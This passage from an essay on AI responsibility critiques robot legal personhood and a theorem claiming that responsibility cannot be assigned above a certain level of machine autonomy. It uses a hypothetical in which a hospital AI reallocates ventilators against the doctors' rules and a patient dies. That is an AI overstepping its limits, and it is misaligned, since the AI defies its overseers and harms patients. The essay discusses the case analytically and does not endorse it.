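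When the machine does have an owner, the proposal could leave victims worse off. Shareholders usually lose no more than they invested when their company can't pay its debts, and a manufacturer might try to get the same protection by making each robot a separate legal person. Suppose a care robot has €100,000 in assets and causes a woman €1 million of harm. If only the robot is liable, she bears €900,000 of the loss. If the manufacturer is liable too, she may recover the full amount, but then the robot's personhood has added nothing. The European Parliament also proposed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, and neither requires the robot to be a legal person.

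Leibo and colleagues think societies could assign even culpability to machines without regarding them as conscious. They are right if culpability only means that a court may impose a sanction. But fining a company affects directors who can change what it does, while fining a robot that feels nothing is at most a precaution. Blame requires moral capacity and legal personhood does not, so making a machine a legal person does not narrow the culpability gap.

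### A theorem about accountability

Tibebu and Shemtaga claim to have proved that, above a certain level of autonomy, no acceptable way of assigning responsibility to individuals exists. They consider groups in which people and AI agents act together, such as a hospital where an AI system reallocates ventilators against the doctors' rules and a patient dies. They require any scheme for dividing up responsibility to meet four conditions:

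- **Attributability:** nobody bears responsibility without having contributed causally to the outcome.
- **Foreseeability Bound:** nobody bears more responsibility than their ability to predict the outcome allows.
- **Non-Vacuity:** for every type of outcome, at least one agent bears more than a trivial share.
- **Completeness:** for every type of outcome, the shares add up to the whole.

They then measure the autonomy of each machine *m* by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One, $\alpha^X(m)$, is the probability that it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. The other, $\alpha^E(m)$, is the degree to which its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Given some assumptions about how the machines choose their actions, no scheme can meet all four conditions if people and machines influence one another in a loop and every machine's autonomy exceeds

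$$\hat{\Lambda}^* = 1 - \frac{1}{|C_{\min}|},$$

where $|C_{\min}|$ is the size of the smallest such loop. For one doctor and one AI system it is 2, so the threshold is 0.5.

A simplified calculation gives an idea of why. Suppose the system's autonomy is 0.6, and this limits how much of the outcome either party could foresee to 0.4. By the Foreseeability Bound, neither can bear more than 0.4 of the responsibility, so together they bear at most

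$$0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.$$

A fifth of the responsibility is left over, which violates Completeness.

Even if the mathematics is correct, the conclusion depends on the conditions, and two of them are doubtful. Completeness assumes that every outcome carries a fixed amount of responsibility and that someone must bear all of it. But no one is responsible when lightning strikes a careful hiker, and two men who push a third off a bridge can each be fully responsible.

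The Foreseeability Bound is even harder to accept if it concerns the particular outcome. Someone who fires into a crowd is fully responsible for whoever dies, even though he can't predict whom he will hit. The hospital couldn't predict which patient would lose a ventilator, but it could predict that a system with permission to override its doctors would sometimes do so. The definition of autonomy strengthens this objection, because a system with a score of 0.6 does things its supervisor wouldn't approve at least 60 per cent of the time. A hospital that kept using such a system could hardly claim that it didn't foresee harm.

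Lawmakers gave up some of these conditions long ago. Strict liability makes people pay for harm they couldn't foresee, and joint and several liability lets a victim claim the whole amount from any one of several wrongdoers. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite the latter as a precedent for the shared forms of accountability they recommend above the threshold, so their practical advice is more modest than talk of impossibility suggests. They also acknowledge that their theorem depends on a specific model. They tested its predictions on 3,000 simulated groups. This is a useful check on the calculations, but it can't show that real hospitals or armies resemble the model.

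The theorem doesn't apply to the drone in Zaporizhzhia during the attack. If the drone had no antenna, nobody could influence it once it was in the air, so there was no loop between people and machine. There might be a loop over a longer period, if engineers study what the drones hit and use the results to train the next ones. But those engineers can see that people died at the petrol station, and their commanders can decide whether to launch any more.
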